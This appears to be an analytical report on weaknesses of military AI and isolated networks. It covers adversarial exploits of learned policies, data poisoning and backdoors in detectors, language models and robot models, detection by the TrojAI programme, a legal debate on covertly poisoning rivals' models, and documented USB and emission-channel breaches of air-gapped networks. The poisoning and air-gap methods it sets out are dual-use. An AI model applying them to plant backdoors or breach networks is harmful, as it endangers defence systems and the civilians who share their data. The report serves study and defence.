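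The weakness found in Go also appears in fighting games. In *FightLadder* (2024), a test based on these games, a newly trained opponent eventually won more than half its games against policies from every training method tested. Policies trained against other learning players were generally harder to exploit than those trained against the game's built-in opponent.

### Simulated air combat and swarms

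Air combat research has mostly tested systems against unfamiliar opponents rather than opponents trained to find a weakness. *Interpretable DRL-based Maneuver Decision of UCAV Dogfight* (2024) describes a simulated fighter that learned against one scripted enemy and then met eight variations of it from 400 random starting positions. It came out ahead against all eight, but did much worse against some than others. It had learned to exploit the manoeuvre its original enemy used to avoid flying too low, so its performance depended heavily on whether the new opponent used that manoeuvre too. An enemy who noticed this could stop using it.

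The usual remedy is to train against more varied opponents. *Augmenting the Robustness of Tactical Maneuver Decision-Making* (2025) reports that a deliberately diverse set of training partners made dogfighting policies considerably more robust. The Go results are a reason for caution, because a policy can do well against many opponents and still lose to one trained specifically to beat it.

False inputs also work against learned policies. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a jammer that has learned how to respond to an enemy radar. The radar disrupted the jammer's choices and detected targets better by adjusting its pulses within their normal limits. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025) tested how satellite-navigation spoofing affected drones that had learned to avoid other aircraft.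 Mission completion rates could hide the harm, because the attack also changed the drones' routes and how much room they left around obstacles. In the stop-sign tests, by contrast, scores on individual frames exaggerated the danger.

Designers can limit the damage by letting the learned policy make only some of the decisions. In *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026), a learned policy decides how a simulated fighter engages the enemy, while rules written by experts handle collision avoidance, reactions to threats and the return to base. If an opponent fooled the policy, those rules would still operate, though they also depend on sensor data.

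In one of that study's set-ups, two aircraft share the same policy and the same picture of the whole scene. Swarms may be built similarly, in which case a single false track could mislead every member at once. Identical policies would also have identical weaknesses, so an exploit that beat one drone might beat them all. There are few sound public tests of this. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning* (Pierron and Lahire, 2026) lists transfer to real aircraft and robustness in unequal fights among the unsolved problems in learned air combat.

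## Can a military model be corrupted before it is deployed?

The weakness that adversaries found in KataGo arose by accident during training. An adversary who can reach a model's training data, or the computers that train it, can also plant a weakness deliberately and choose what triggers it. A weapon's model could be corrupted this way years before a battle, perhaps in a civilian laboratory with no connection to the armed forces.

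### A mark on a few trucks

Suppose a contractor collects 10,000 aerial photographs to train a vehicle detector. Someone adds a small yellow square to the roof of a truck in 100 of them and changes the label from "truck" to "tractor". Training then looks for the parameters *θ* that give the lowest total error over both groups of images:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{\text{clean}} L\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\sum_{\text{marked}} L\big(f_\theta(x'),y'\big)$$

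In these sums, *f* is the detector, *L* is the error, *x* is an untouched image with its correct label *y*, and *x′* is a marked image with its false label *y′*. If the 100 false labels were on images of unmarked trucks, they would contradict thousands of correct examples and have little effect on the detector. The square removes the contradiction, because the detector can keep both sums low by labelling plain trucks "truck" and marked trucks "tractor". This creates a backdoor that anyone can use by painting a yellow square on a truck.

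An ordinary accuracy test would miss this. Developers test a detector on images they kept out of training. If those images come from a separate source, no truck in them has a yellow square, and the detector does as well as a clean one. If they come from the same tampered collection, about 1 percent carry both the square and the false label, so the detector gets credit each time it calls a marked truck a tractor. Even correctly labelled trucks with the square would barely affect the result if there were few of them. When a share *q* of the test images carry the mark, the measured accuracy is

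$$A=(1-q)\,A_{\text{clean}}+q\,A_{\text{marked}}$$

If *q* is one in a thousand, a backdoor that works every time lowers the score by at most 0.1 percentage points.

### How well this works on detectors

Real detectors are harder to backdoor than the example suggests. *BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) used a public collection of everyday photographs to compare attacks that make a detector miss marked objects. The paper's own method assumes that the attacker controls the training run and can penalise the detector for recognising marked objects.

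| Detector | Average precision without backdoor | Average precision with backdoor | Marked objects hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 39.2 | 38.0 | 97% |
| Faster R-CNN | 37.0 | 36.1 | 98% |
| DINO | 50.4 | 44.4 | 98% |

The backdoor lowered DINO's precision by six points, to 44.4. Anyone with a clean copy would notice the drop, but a buyer usually has only the model the supplier delivered, and 44.4 looks respectable.

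Attackers who could tamper only with the training data did worse on two of the detectors. At best, they hid 55 percent of marked objects from FCOS and 62 percent from Faster R-CNN. Dunnett and colleagues conclude that data poisoning alone is unreliable against detectors. However, two of the data-only methods hid more than 97 percent of marked objects from DINO, the newest of the three, so the conclusion may not hold for current designs. A data-only attack meant to produce a false label did so for over 99 percent of marked objects, but the detectors also reported the correct label for 45 to 76 percent of them, so a drone's software might still act on the correct one.

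The trigger also has to work wherever it appears in the picture. In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) trained a detector with the trigger always in the same corner, and the backdoor's success rate averaged only about 4 percent across 144 positions. To address this, they used a mug as the trigger and trained on pictures of it from several angles, at several sizes and in several places. An everyday object makes a practical trigger because it doesn't depend on the fine detail that an adversarial patch loses when a camera sees it from high up.

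### Who could tamper, and where

Developers often build military vehicle detectors from networks already trained on millions of ordinary public photographs, because these networks need fewer labelled pictures of tanks. Anyone who can publish on the web may be able to influence that public data. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) report in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* that parts of some large collections sit on web domains whose registration can lapse, and that a new owner can then change what later users download. Staheli (2026), in *Chinese Data Strategy and Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, told a US congressional commission that many American developers of language models rely on the same few snapshots of the web. Poisoned data in one snapshot could therefore reach many models that seem independent.

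Many developers skip this stage and download pretrained weights, the parameters of a model that somebody else has trained. Whoever trained the model could have planted a backdoor, and so could anyone who modified it and uploaded it again. According to Staheli, the model-sharing site Hugging Face and a security company reported potentially malicious code from accounts whose names imitated well-known AI companies. That is conventional malware rather than a backdoor in the model's behaviour, but such accounts could also distribute backdoored models.

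Next, contractors collect military images, and annotators draw boxes and assign labels. Either group can tamper with the data as in the truck example. Checking every label would catch that, but Reese and colleagues describe "clean-label" poisoning, in which slightly altered images keep their correct labels and no single example looks suspicious.

Fine-tuning then adapts the general model to the military task. The people who run this stage, and anyone who breaks into their computers, have the control that made Dunnett and colleagues' attack so reliable. Reese and colleagues report that security researchers found flaws in commercial AI platforms run by SAP and Hugging Face that exposed customers' private models or data. They also cite press reports that an intern at the Chinese company ByteDance sabotaged model training. After fine-tuning, the model goes to testers and then to the weapon. An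 intruder could still alter the file on the way or after it arrives.

The stages of development that are easiest to reach give an attacker the least control. Someone who poisons a public dataset doesn't know which military will use it, what labels the final detector will have, or whether later training will erase the backdoor. An insider at a contractor may know all of this, but has to get hired and avoid being caught.

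### How few documents are enough?

In October 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute published evidence that poisoning a language model does not require an enormous amount of material, even though these models learn from so much text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish.

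With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally without it, but with 100 the attack failed. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of its training data, compared with 0.0035 percent for the smallest. The attack may still have worked on the largest model because larger models need fewer examples to learn a pattern, which would offset the dilution.

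The poisoned pretraining data made models produce gibberish, which is a nuisance rather than a weapon, and taught a partly trained model to switch from English to German. The team did not use pretraining poison to make a model do anything dangerous, or test whether the backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In separate experiments on that later stage, poisoned examples did make models comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present, and the number of examples again mattered more than their share of the data. That attack requires access to a developer's fine-tuning data, which is much harder to get than publishing text on the public web.

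### Does the backdoor survive later training?

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor planted during pretraining could survive later training and cause harmful actions. They poisoned 0.1 percent of the text used to pretrain three small language models, then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. When the trigger appeared, the agent could run a command the attacker had chosen. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 percent of prompts, compared with 51.9 percent for the middle model and 13.1 percent for the smallest. The poisoned models scored about the same as clean ones on ordinary benchmarks.

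Counting the best of 32 attempts suits an attacker who gets many chances, but not one whose target weapon meets the trigger only once. If every prompt carried the same risk, an agent that ran the command on only 8 percent of attempts would also reach about 92.7 percent. The 92.7 percent result also depended on using ordinary text that would occur naturally on the target's computer as the trigger. A rare string that the attacker had to insert worked on only 10.5 percent of prompts.

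At 0.1 percent, the poison also amounted to roughly 500,000 documents, far more than 250. When Hu and colleagues used 2,500 documents with the rare string, the largest model ran the command on 1.4 percent of prompts, a result from a single training run. So 250 documents probably wouldn't be enough to plant a complicated behaviour that has to survive the whole training process. But an attacker might manage the larger dose. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that tampering with Wikipedia alone could poison about 0.27 percent of one common training collection. The attack also succeeded more often in larger models, and the leading models have far more than 4 billion parameters.

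Other backdoors disappear in later training. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that poisoning 2 percent of the examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests created a backdoor that worked more than 90 percent of the time, but that one further round of clean training on human preferences deactivated it. Hu and colleagues' backdoor survived the same type of training. The likely reason for the difference is that preference training for safety directly opposes compliance with harmful requests, but has little to do with which commands an agent types. An earlier experiment that Reese and colleagues summarise fits this explanation. Three of its four pretraining backdoors measurably survived later training, and the one that did not persist as strongly was meant to make models comply with harmful requests.

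### Models that move robots

Vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a spoken or written instruction and output a robot's movements, are the civilian models most similar to one that steers a weapon. *State Backdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor that activates when a robot arm starts from a particular position. It succeeded more than 90 percent of the time across five models and five real-world tasks without harming normal performance. Because the trigger never appears in the camera image, a defender could not find it by searching the training images for suspicious marks.

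*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) attacks a robot's whole movement instead of a single output, so that a robot told to pick up a bowl might pick up a cup. This is harder because the backdoor has to keep control through many steps as the view changes, but the attack needed to poison only 1 percent of the training data. *StepTrigger* (2026), on legged robots, warns that a compromised planner could choose unsafe waypoints or cause collisions and still pass standard validation. None of these experiments used a drone or a weapon, but they suggest that feedback from the robot's own movements doesn't reliably correct a planted error.

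### Searching for backdoors

The US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, announced the TrojAI programme in 2019 to find out whether a buyer could detect a backdoor in a finished model. Its test team built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, and research teams competed to tell them apart.

Weight analysis and trigger inversion did best. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters. It is fast but works less well on large models. Trigger inversion searches for an input pattern that consistently makes the model misbehave, much as an attacker computes an adversarial patch. An unusually effective pattern is treated as a sign of a backdoor. Trigger inversion needs far more computing power than weight analysis but was arguably more successful.

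The programme scored detectors by AUC, which is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. These are the best scores that Reese and colleagues list for trigger inversion in some of the rounds:

| Type of model | Round | Models in test set | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
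| Image classifiers | February 2021 | 288 | 0.93 |
| Object detectors | August 2022 | 144 | 0.96 |
| Object detectors | February 2023 | 185 | 0.93 |
| Network-traffic classifiers | February 2024 | 48 | 0.71 |
| Language models | April 2024 | 12 | 1.00 |

A detector with an AUC of 0.96 could, for example, catch 90 percent of backdoored models while wrongly flagging 10 percent of clean ones. The AUC is not the percentage of backdoors it catches. Such a detector is useful in a contest where half the models have backdoors. But if only 10 models in 1,000 had them, it would catch 9 and flag 99 clean models, so about 92 percent of its alarms would be false.

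The perfect score on language models is the least reliable result in the table because it is based on 12 models. The test team later tried the four best detectors on another 12 models, whose backdoors worked less than 95 percent of the time. Performance varied widely, and at worst was about as good as guessing. Weaker backdoors made little difference in a round on question-answering models, so they don't always make detection harder. But the largest models in the programme had only 9 billion parameters, and Reese and colleagues consider the traditional detection methods obsolete for today's large language models.

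False alarms often occurred because clean models had learned accidental shortcuts, such as treating a grassy background as evidence of a cow. An enemy could exploit such a shortcut much like a planted trigger, so a flagged model may deserve a military tester's attention even if nobody tampered with it. Many detectors were also sensitive to details of how the test team had trained the models, and methods built for images needed substantial work before they could handle language.

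Confirming that a backdoor has been removed is harder than finding one. In one test on image classifiers, the best correction method cut the trigger's success rate to 7 percent while keeping accuracy on ordinary images at 96 percent. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem because a defender can't be certain that nothing remains.

### What has happened outside the laboratory

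There is no publicly confirmed case of an adversary poisoning or backdooring a military model. Reese and colleagues say hidden triggers are "not currently being seen in the wild", and scans of public model repositories with TrojAI's detection methods found no coordinated attack on widely used systems.

By contrast, a July 2026 report from INSS, an Israeli security research institute, calls data poisoning "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability". Its four examples are users corrupting Microsoft's Tay chatbot in 2016, manipulation of Wikipedia and a public image collection, a Russian-linked network that places propaganda where language models may absorb it, and tampered medical data that misdirected a model for the drug warfarin. The examples support the claim for civilian AI, but none involves a military model or a hidden trigger in a weapon.

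The lack of public cases is only weak evidence that none exist. A dormant backdoor causes no visible harm, and a government that found one would have good reason to keep it secret. Still, the misdirected strikes and misidentified ships described in discussions of poisoned military models remain hypothetical.

### Should a state poison its rivals' models?

In *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), published in Articles of War by a law forum at West Point, the US Army lawyer Aaron Conti proposed that the United States covertly poison the military AI of adversaries such as China and Russia. The legal basis would be Title 50 of the US Code, which allows covert action if the president formally approves it and Congress is notified. Conti argues that poisoning takes few resources to carry out but many to detect, and that even suspecting it could make an enemy return to slower human decisions.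 He considers using a compromised engineer on the other side the method most likely to succeed, but also the riskiest.

Conti concedes several of the objections. Rivals could do the same to the United States, which is particularly exposed because it relies on open-source, commercial and foreign data. An enemy might keep using a degraded weapon and blame Washington if it killed civilians. The practice could also erode trust in AI generally. He answers that planners can choose purely military targets and design triggers that work only in clearly defined military situations.

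That answer requires more control than the published experiments support. An attacker outside the rival's laboratory can't check whether a backdoor survived fine-tuning, or whether it responds only to the intended trigger. The promised "decisive asymmetric advantage" therefore depends on a backdoor that the attacker may be unable to test before using it. An insider could test it, but the operation would then depend on espionage as much as on poisoning.

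Samuel White, of the National University of Singapore, raises a different objection in Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026). He argues that poisoned data can do civilians more harm than poisoned fuel in an armoured vehicle, because civilian and military systems share and reuse data. The poisoned data can spread to hospitals or aid agencies and may be impossible to remove completely. The experiments partly support him on removal. Training on clean data sometimes deactivates a backdoor, but nobody can yet guarantee that it will.

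White also describes a gap in the law. International humanitarian law, the rules on the conduct of war, applies once an armed conflict exists. If a poisoned system malfunctions during a war, that law covers its use, and poisoning carried out during the war may itself count as an attack. But states would do most of their poisoning in peacetime, and harm that appears later doesn't bring the earlier act under the laws of war. Human rights law may cover some cases that foreseeably affect civilians, but its reach abroad is limited. General rules between states still apply in peacetime, but they were not written with tampered training data in mind.

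White suggests applying the Martens Clause, an 1899 provision that keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" where treaties are silent. Applying it to poisoning would mean considering whether the harm was foreseeable, whether civilians depend on the system, and whether anyone can undo the damage. White acknowledges that the clause supplies no detailed rules and that most lawyers regard it as part of the law of war, which would leave the peacetime gap open. Proof would also remain a problem, because a state that finds an apparent backdoor may be unable to tell who planted it, or whether the model simply learned a bad shortcut.

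## How have air-gapped military networks been breached?

Isolated military networks still need maps, mission plans and updates from outside, so people carry data across the air gap. Most publicly documented intrusions have come in with that data. A poisoned dataset or a backdoored model could reach an isolated weapon system the same way.

### Why isolated networks still exchange data

Data also has to leave air-gapped networks, as when a drone unit copies off video after a flight. Technicians connect laptops to find faults, and analysts copy in reports from less secret networks. Voster (2026) notes in *The Thin Air Gap* that USB devices often carry updates to industrial machinery. Radars and ground stations need updates too. Japan's military keeps classified information on a closed network and uses USB drives to bring in outside data when necessary, according to BenLurkin (2026), in *Fake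 USB Sticks Spread China-Linked Virus in Japan's Army*, a forum repost of a Newsweek article.

Networks described as isolated vary widely. One may be a single computer in a locked room that exchanges files once a month. SIPRNet, the US military's network for secret information, connects bases around the world, and any of its many users may have a reason to plug in a device.

### Getting in, getting data out and keeping control

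An intruder can infect an isolated computer with one successful delivery of a malicious program. Stealing data also requires a way to get the data out, usually the same USB drive when it returns to an online computer. Controlling the isolated computer requires repeated trips, because the intruder has to send orders, see the results and send new orders.

Suppose an officer carries a drive into an isolated network every Monday and back to an online computer every Friday. An intruder using that drive could send one order and receive one answer a week. A drone corrects its course many times a second, so nobody could steer one in flight this way. The intruder would have to write the harmful behaviour into the program beforehand, with no way to correct a mistake and perhaps no sign that the program ever ran. Sabotage is still possible, as the Stuxnet worm's damage to Iranian centrifuges showed,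 but it requires much better advance knowledge than spying does.

### Agent.btz and the disputed USB drive

In October 2008 the US National Security Agency found a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer, on classified American military networks. The worm, Agent.btz, copied itself onto any USB drive plugged into an infected machine. Its attempts to contact a server on the internet helped analysts notice it. The Pentagon banned USB drives that November and spent about 14 months cleaning up.

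Accounts conflict on how the worm got in. William Lynn, then deputy secretary of defence, wrote in 2010 that it began with an infected drive in a military laptop at a base in the Middle East, and that a foreign intelligence agency had put the code on the drive. The Washington Post reported in 2011 that investigators suspected somebody in Afghanistan had used a drive at an internet café and then in a classified computer. The journalist Fred Kaplan later wrote that Russia had supplied infected drives to kiosks in Kabul, hoping that an American would buy one. *Четырнадцать месяцев позора Пентагона после похода за флешками в соседний ларек* ("Fourteen months of Pentagon shame after a trip to a nearby kiosk for flash drives"; Antipov, 2026) repeats the kiosk version.

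In the café version, the breach could have been an accident. Agent.btz was already spreading on ordinary computers in 2008, and a worm that copies itself to every drive will eventually reach one that somebody takes to work. The kiosk version describes a planned operation against the military. Nobody has published evidence that settles which version is right. Many researchers attribute the worm to Turla, a group that Western governments link to Russian intelligence, but ESET (2021), a Slovak security company, notes that other experts are not convinced.

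It is also unclear what the worm achieved. Lynn called it a "digital beachhead" from which data could flow to foreign servers, but this describes only a possibility. Wired pointed out at the time that SIPRNet has very little connection to the public internet, so the worm's makers may not have known it had got in. Although there is good public evidence that Agent.btz entered classified networks, there is none that it carried classified documents out.

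Pilots used USB drives to plan combat flights in those years. A 2026 column in The Register describes US Air Force pilots who planned missions over Afghanistan with infected drives, as quoted in a news forum post, *US Air Force Pilots Used Malware-laden USB Drives* (LampLighter, 2026). This may be the same outbreak.

### The drone ground stations at Creech

Wired reported in October 2011 that a virus had infected the cockpits that crews at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada used to fly Predator and Reaper drones over Afghanistan and other war zones. According to its anonymous sources, the virus recorded the pilots' keystrokes, had reached both classified and unclassified machines, and kept coming back after technicians removed it. Drone units used removable drives to load map updates and move mission videos between computers, and the sources thought the virus had spread that way.

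The Air Force gave a milder account a few days later. It said the malware stole login details but did not record keystrokes, and was a common nuisance not designed to send out video or damage files. It had turned up on portable hard drives that the base had approved for moving data, and on a support network separate from the system pilots use to fly the aircraft. An official told the Associated Press that criminals normally used this kind of malware against people who gamble or play games online.

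The Air Force had reason to play the incident down, but it had also examined the machines, and its explanation is consistent with malware that was not aimed at drones. Both accounts say removable drives carried the malware, and neither reports that a crew lost control of an aircraft or that secrets leaked. Creech is the closest public case to an intrusion into an uncrewed weapon, and it was probably an accident. It is still worrying because an attacker who had studied the base could have used the same drives.

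### A cable in South Korea

South Korea's defence ministry said in December 2016 that intruders had reached its military intranet, which was supposed to be separate from the internet. Investigators traced the intrusion to a server that distributed antivirus updates. A contractor had left the intranet connected to the internet at a military data centre, reportedly for more than a year, so the intruders could cross without a USB drive. They infected about 3,200 computers, about 700 of them on the intranet.

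In October 2017 Rhee Cheol-hee, a member of parliament, said that the intruders had taken 235 gigabytes of documents, including plans for war with North Korea. The ministry had been unable to identify about 80 percent of the material. South Korea blamed North Korea, which denied responsibility.

This case is included because the people who used the intranet believed it was isolated and stored war plans on it accordingly, though some would exclude it because a forgotten cable had already bridged the air gap. That live connection let the intruders do everything at network speed. Getting 235 gigabytes out on USB drives would have taken many trips and a good deal of luck.

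### Reaching an isolated network through its neighbours

Trend Micro's *Tropic Trooper’s USBferry Targets Air-Gapped Networks* describes how Tropic Trooper, an espionage group active since 2011, tried to breach the isolated networks of the Taiwanese and Philippine militaries with USB malware in use since 2014. The group knew that armed forces might check fingerprints or scan USB drives on a quarantined computer before use, so it broke into related organisations with weaker security. In one case, it moved from a military hospital to the military's isolated network.

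The malware checked whether its host computer had a network connection. If there was none, the malware copied files to the USB drive, to send once the drive was back in an online computer. The group mostly wanted documents about defence, ships and the sea. Trend Micro says it observed the move from the hospital, which is stronger evidence than finding code capable of it, but it doesn't say how much the group stole from the isolated network.

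GoldenJackal's known victims are diplomatic and governmental rather than military. They include a South Asian embassy in Belarus and a government organisation in the European Union, according to The Record's *State-backed ‘GoldenJackal’ hackers deploy new tools against government entities*. ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (2024) reports that in the later attacks the group gave infected computers different jobs. Some collected and sorted files, some passed commands and settings to other machines, and some sent the stolen files out.

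When the USB drive was first plugged into an isolated computer, the malware apparently only gathered information about the system, and it began to collect files when the drive was plugged in again. This design needs only a drive that returns to the same computer, as most do in an office that moves data by USB. The attackers may also have known very well which drives people carried in and out, as CPO Magazine infers, but the design didn't require it.

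Nobody has established who GoldenJackal is or how it first got into its victims' networks. The Record reports that ESET suspects the group's members speak Russian. CPO Magazine reports that the malware shares a communication method with Turla's, but that some researchers have linked the group to North Korean military intelligence.

### What 17 sets of tools had in common

ESET's 2021 study compared all 17 publicly known "frameworks" for attacking air-gapped networks, spread over 15 years. A framework is a set of malicious programs that work together. All 17 used USB drives to cross the gap, attacked Windows and did some form of spying. More than three quarters relied on malicious shortcut files or on autorun, a Windows feature that starts a program when somebody plugs in a drive.

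Most of the malware frameworks worked remotely. The attackers infected an online computer, waited for somebody to plug in a USB drive, and let that person carry the malware across the air gap. A few apparently needed a helper on site to prepare the drive and bring the stolen files out. About half could only carry data outwards, so their makers had to set the malware's tasks in advance and could not update it. Most of the others accepted just a few commands, such as stealing files that matched a pattern.

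SecurityWeek's *17 Malware Frameworks Target Air-Gapped Systems for Espionage* lists frameworks built by Sednit, a Russian group, and by Equation Group, which researchers widely link to the US National Security Agency. Three more are known only from Vault 7, a leak of CIA documents.

ESET's results are uniform partly because of how it chose its cases. It counted only malware that sets up a hidden offline channel back to the attacker, whether two-way or outward only. This excludes malware that sabotages a system without sending anything back, which partly explains why every framework it studied was used for spying. It also excludes South Korea's forgotten cable and the ordinary malware at Creech.

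Discovery is also slow and uneven. Security companies find new malware largely through reports that their products send from customers' computers, and isolated computers send none. The oldest sample of Sednit's USBStealer dates from 2005, but the malware was not publicly described until 2014. Reported activity from most frameworks stopped soon after they were exposed. SecurityWeek suggests that the attackers may have dropped them, or that antivirus software on isolated machines may have been too old to recognise them. The study is therefore a poor guide to how often air gaps are crossed, though it is a good guide to how known attackers have done it.

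### Does the pattern still hold?

The cases disclosed in 2025 and 2026 mostly fit this pattern. The clearest military case is from Japan. In June 2026 the newspaper Nikkei reported, based on leaked documents, that the army had used infected USB drives for nearly a year. Cluley (2026), in *USB drives carrying China-linked malware infected Japanese military networks*, writes that the drives arrived in March 2024 during earthquake relief, outside normal procurement. In February 2025 staff at a regional headquarters near Osaka noticed a computer running slowly. Investigators found the same malware on six of eight drives.

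According to CyberInsider, investigators examined about 480 computers and found that more than 50 had been connected to one of the infected drives. Nearly half of those belonged to isolated networks with highly classified information, including command-and-control data. The army's rules required drives to be scanned for viruses when purchased and while in use, but its security software had skipped these drives, and investigators could not work out why.

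The malware matched a strain that an American company had linked to a Chinese hacking group, but that doesn't show that the group was targeting the Japanese army. The drives were cheap counterfeits that claimed to hold a terabyte and held about 240 gigabytes. Online shops sold others with the same malware, and Cluley reports infections in Japanese factories and research facilities too. A worm can keep spreading through a careless supply chain long after its makers have lost interest in it. The defence ministry said that the malware could only copy itself and had sent nothing out, but the ministry is not a neutral source.

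The source of the drives is still unknown. The internal documents list Ishikawa Prefecture as the supplier, but the prefecture found no record of buying them, according to Seo (2026), in *Japan to Launch Nationwide Audit*. The government responded with a survey of USB drives in all 1,788 prefectures and municipalities. An earlier survey had found that only about 10 percent strictly enforced their criteria for choosing equipment.

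*APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) describes Ruby Jumper, a campaign that the security company Zscaler discovered in December 2025 and attributes with high confidence to a group backed by North Korea. One of the group's tools spreads to new computers by replacing the owner's files on a USB drive with shortcuts. Another uses the drive to deliver commands to isolated machines and collect their responses. Together, the tools could get into an isolated network, control machines there and get data out, but only as fast as someone carried the drive between computers. The paper is evidence that the group intended to breach isolated networks and was able to, but it names none that the group actually entered.

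Not all USB worms are designed to cross air gaps. IBM's *Hive0154, aka Mustang Panda, drops updated Toneshell backdoor* describes SnakeDisk, a worm that runs only on devices in Thailand, which it identifies by their internet address. A computer that never goes online would have no such address, so SnakeDisk, at least in that version, looks better suited to connected machines.

Most of these breaches still involved USB drives and Windows, and where the attacker's purpose is clear, it was usually spying. In the Japan and Creech cases, malware entered a military network without anyone sending it there, a kind of breach missing from ESET's list.

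### Sound, light, heat and radio

Researchers have found many other ways to get data off an isolated computer in the laboratory. A program on the computer can signal ones and zeros to a nearby device by, for example, changing a fan's speed or flashing a light. Mordechai Guri of Ben-Gurion University in Israel and his colleagues have built many of these channels. BitWhisper uses heat detected by a second computer's temperature sensors, Fansmitter uses fan noise, RAMBO uses radio emissions from memory chips, and LED-it-GO uses a hard drive's activity light.

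The table shows how long each method would take to send two kinds of secret at the fastest rate the researchers published for it.

| Channel | Top rate | 256-bit encryption key | 1-megabyte document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat (BitWhisper) | 8 bits an hour | 32 hours | 114 years |
| Fan noise (Fansmitter) | 900 bits an hour | 17 minutes | 1 year |
| Radio (RAMBO) | 1,000 bits a second | 0.3 seconds | 2.2 hours |
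| Drive light (LED-it-GO) | 4,000 bits a second | under 0.1 seconds | 33 minutes |

These channels are fast enough to steal passwords and encryption keys, but even the fastest would need about 15 years to send the 235 gigabytes taken from South Korea's data centre. The rates were also measured in good conditions, with a suitable receiver close by. The heat channel works over about 40 centimetres, and the light channel needs a clear view of the light and a fast sensor to reach its top speed.

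All of them need malware on the isolated computer first, so they can replace the drive for carrying data out but not for bringing malware in. *SPECTER Attack Uses USB Power Signals to Leak Data From Air-Gapped PCs* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that SPECTER leaks data by changing the power a computer supplies through its USB ports, for example to a charging phone. It also works only on a computer that an attacker has already compromised.

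ESET found no confirmed case of an emission channel being used in a real attack. Some uses had been alleged, but no public analysis of them had been reviewed by other experts. The recent cases have not changed that. Such attacks could have gone undetected, because a blinking light leaves little for an investigator to find. Still, an attacker who has already got malware in by USB can usually wait for the same drive to carry data out, which is simpler and moves far more of it. Emission channels would make most sense where drives go in and never come out, and where somebody can put a receiver in or near the room.

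Armed forces take accidental emissions seriously because spies have intercepted them from cipher machines and screens since the Cold War. The American shielding standards known as TEMPEST exist for that reason. ESET advises dealing first with the USB methods that attackers have actually used.

### Defences, and what gets past them

**Controlling removable media** is the most direct defence against these breaches. An organisation can disable USB ports, allow only approved drives, and stop programs from running off them. SecurityWeek lists similar measures, plus cleaning each drive before it enters the isolated side. A complete ban is hard to maintain because people still need to move data. The Pentagon relaxed its own ban in early 2010.

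Approved drives can carry malware, as the hard drives at Creech did. Kaspersky's *A new attack on secure USB drives* (2024) describes a drive that a government body in Southeast Asia had developed for sensitive files. Attackers put malicious code into the software that controlled access to the drive, and the code stole files from the protected section and spread to other drives of the same type. In Japan, an emergency allowed unapproved drives to bypass the normal process.

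Rules about drives also don't stop a person who has legitimate access and means harm. In early 2010 Chelsea Manning, an American army intelligence analyst, copied hundreds of thousands of documents from classified systems onto a rewritable CD. Insiders are also the main concern in Hindustan Times' *Insider threats, network air gaps, secret rooms* (2026), which covers a warning by the head of India's air force about isolated defence networks.

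**One-way links** remove the need for many of the removable drives. In a data diode, one side has only a transmitter and the other only a receiver, often joined by an optical fibre, so data cannot travel back whatever the software does. A diode pointing into the isolated network lets updates in and stops stolen files from leaving by that link, but it also lets in malicious updates. If the diode points outwards, a ground station can send out its video without exposing itself to commands from outside, but malware already inside can leak data through the link.

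Without a return path, the sender also cannot confirm that a file arrived, so it has to send extra copies or extra data to repair errors. Many systems need traffic both ways, but installing two diodes in opposite directions gives a patient intruder a route in and a route out. A diode also cannot block data carried by a USB drive or a forgotten cable elsewhere in the building.

**Inspection** takes place where data crosses between networks. A separate computer scans each drive, or a "guard" between two networks checks every file against set rules. Some guards rebuild documents in a simpler format, which removes hidden code even if no scanner recognises it. Scanning alone misses malware that is new or well disguised, and Japan's scanners missed an old worm because they did not scan the drives.

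Inspection is even less effective against false content. A guard can check whether a map file has the right format, but not whether a bridge is in the right place. A model file consists mostly of numbers, and a backdoored model's numbers look as valid as a clean one's. The TrojAI programme's results suggest that inspection at the air gap could not reliably tell the two models apart.

Alexis Dorais-Joncas of ESET warns that an air gap does not protect a network from outdated systems or poor employee habits. Isolated machines need updates but are hard to update, so old flaws remain on them for longer. Each update also has to cross the air gap, which can give attackers a way in. In South Korea, the intruders came through the server that delivered the antivirus updates.

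## What can an intruder change inside an isolated system?

The best-documented sabotage of an isolated system is Stuxnet, a worm that security researchers discovered in 2010. It damaged centrifuges at Natanz, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant whose control system had no internet connection. Journalists and researchers widely attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has acknowledged it.

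### How Stuxnet falsified a control loop

A centrifuge spins uranium gas at very high speed to separate its lighter and heavier forms. The centrifuges at Natanz worked in groups of 164, called cascades. Sensors measured conditions such as pressure, and an industrial computer adjusted the equipment in response. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1*, a vibration sensor could also signal a shut-off before a centrifuge broke. The plant therefore ran as a closed loop, and operators supervised it on screens in a control room.

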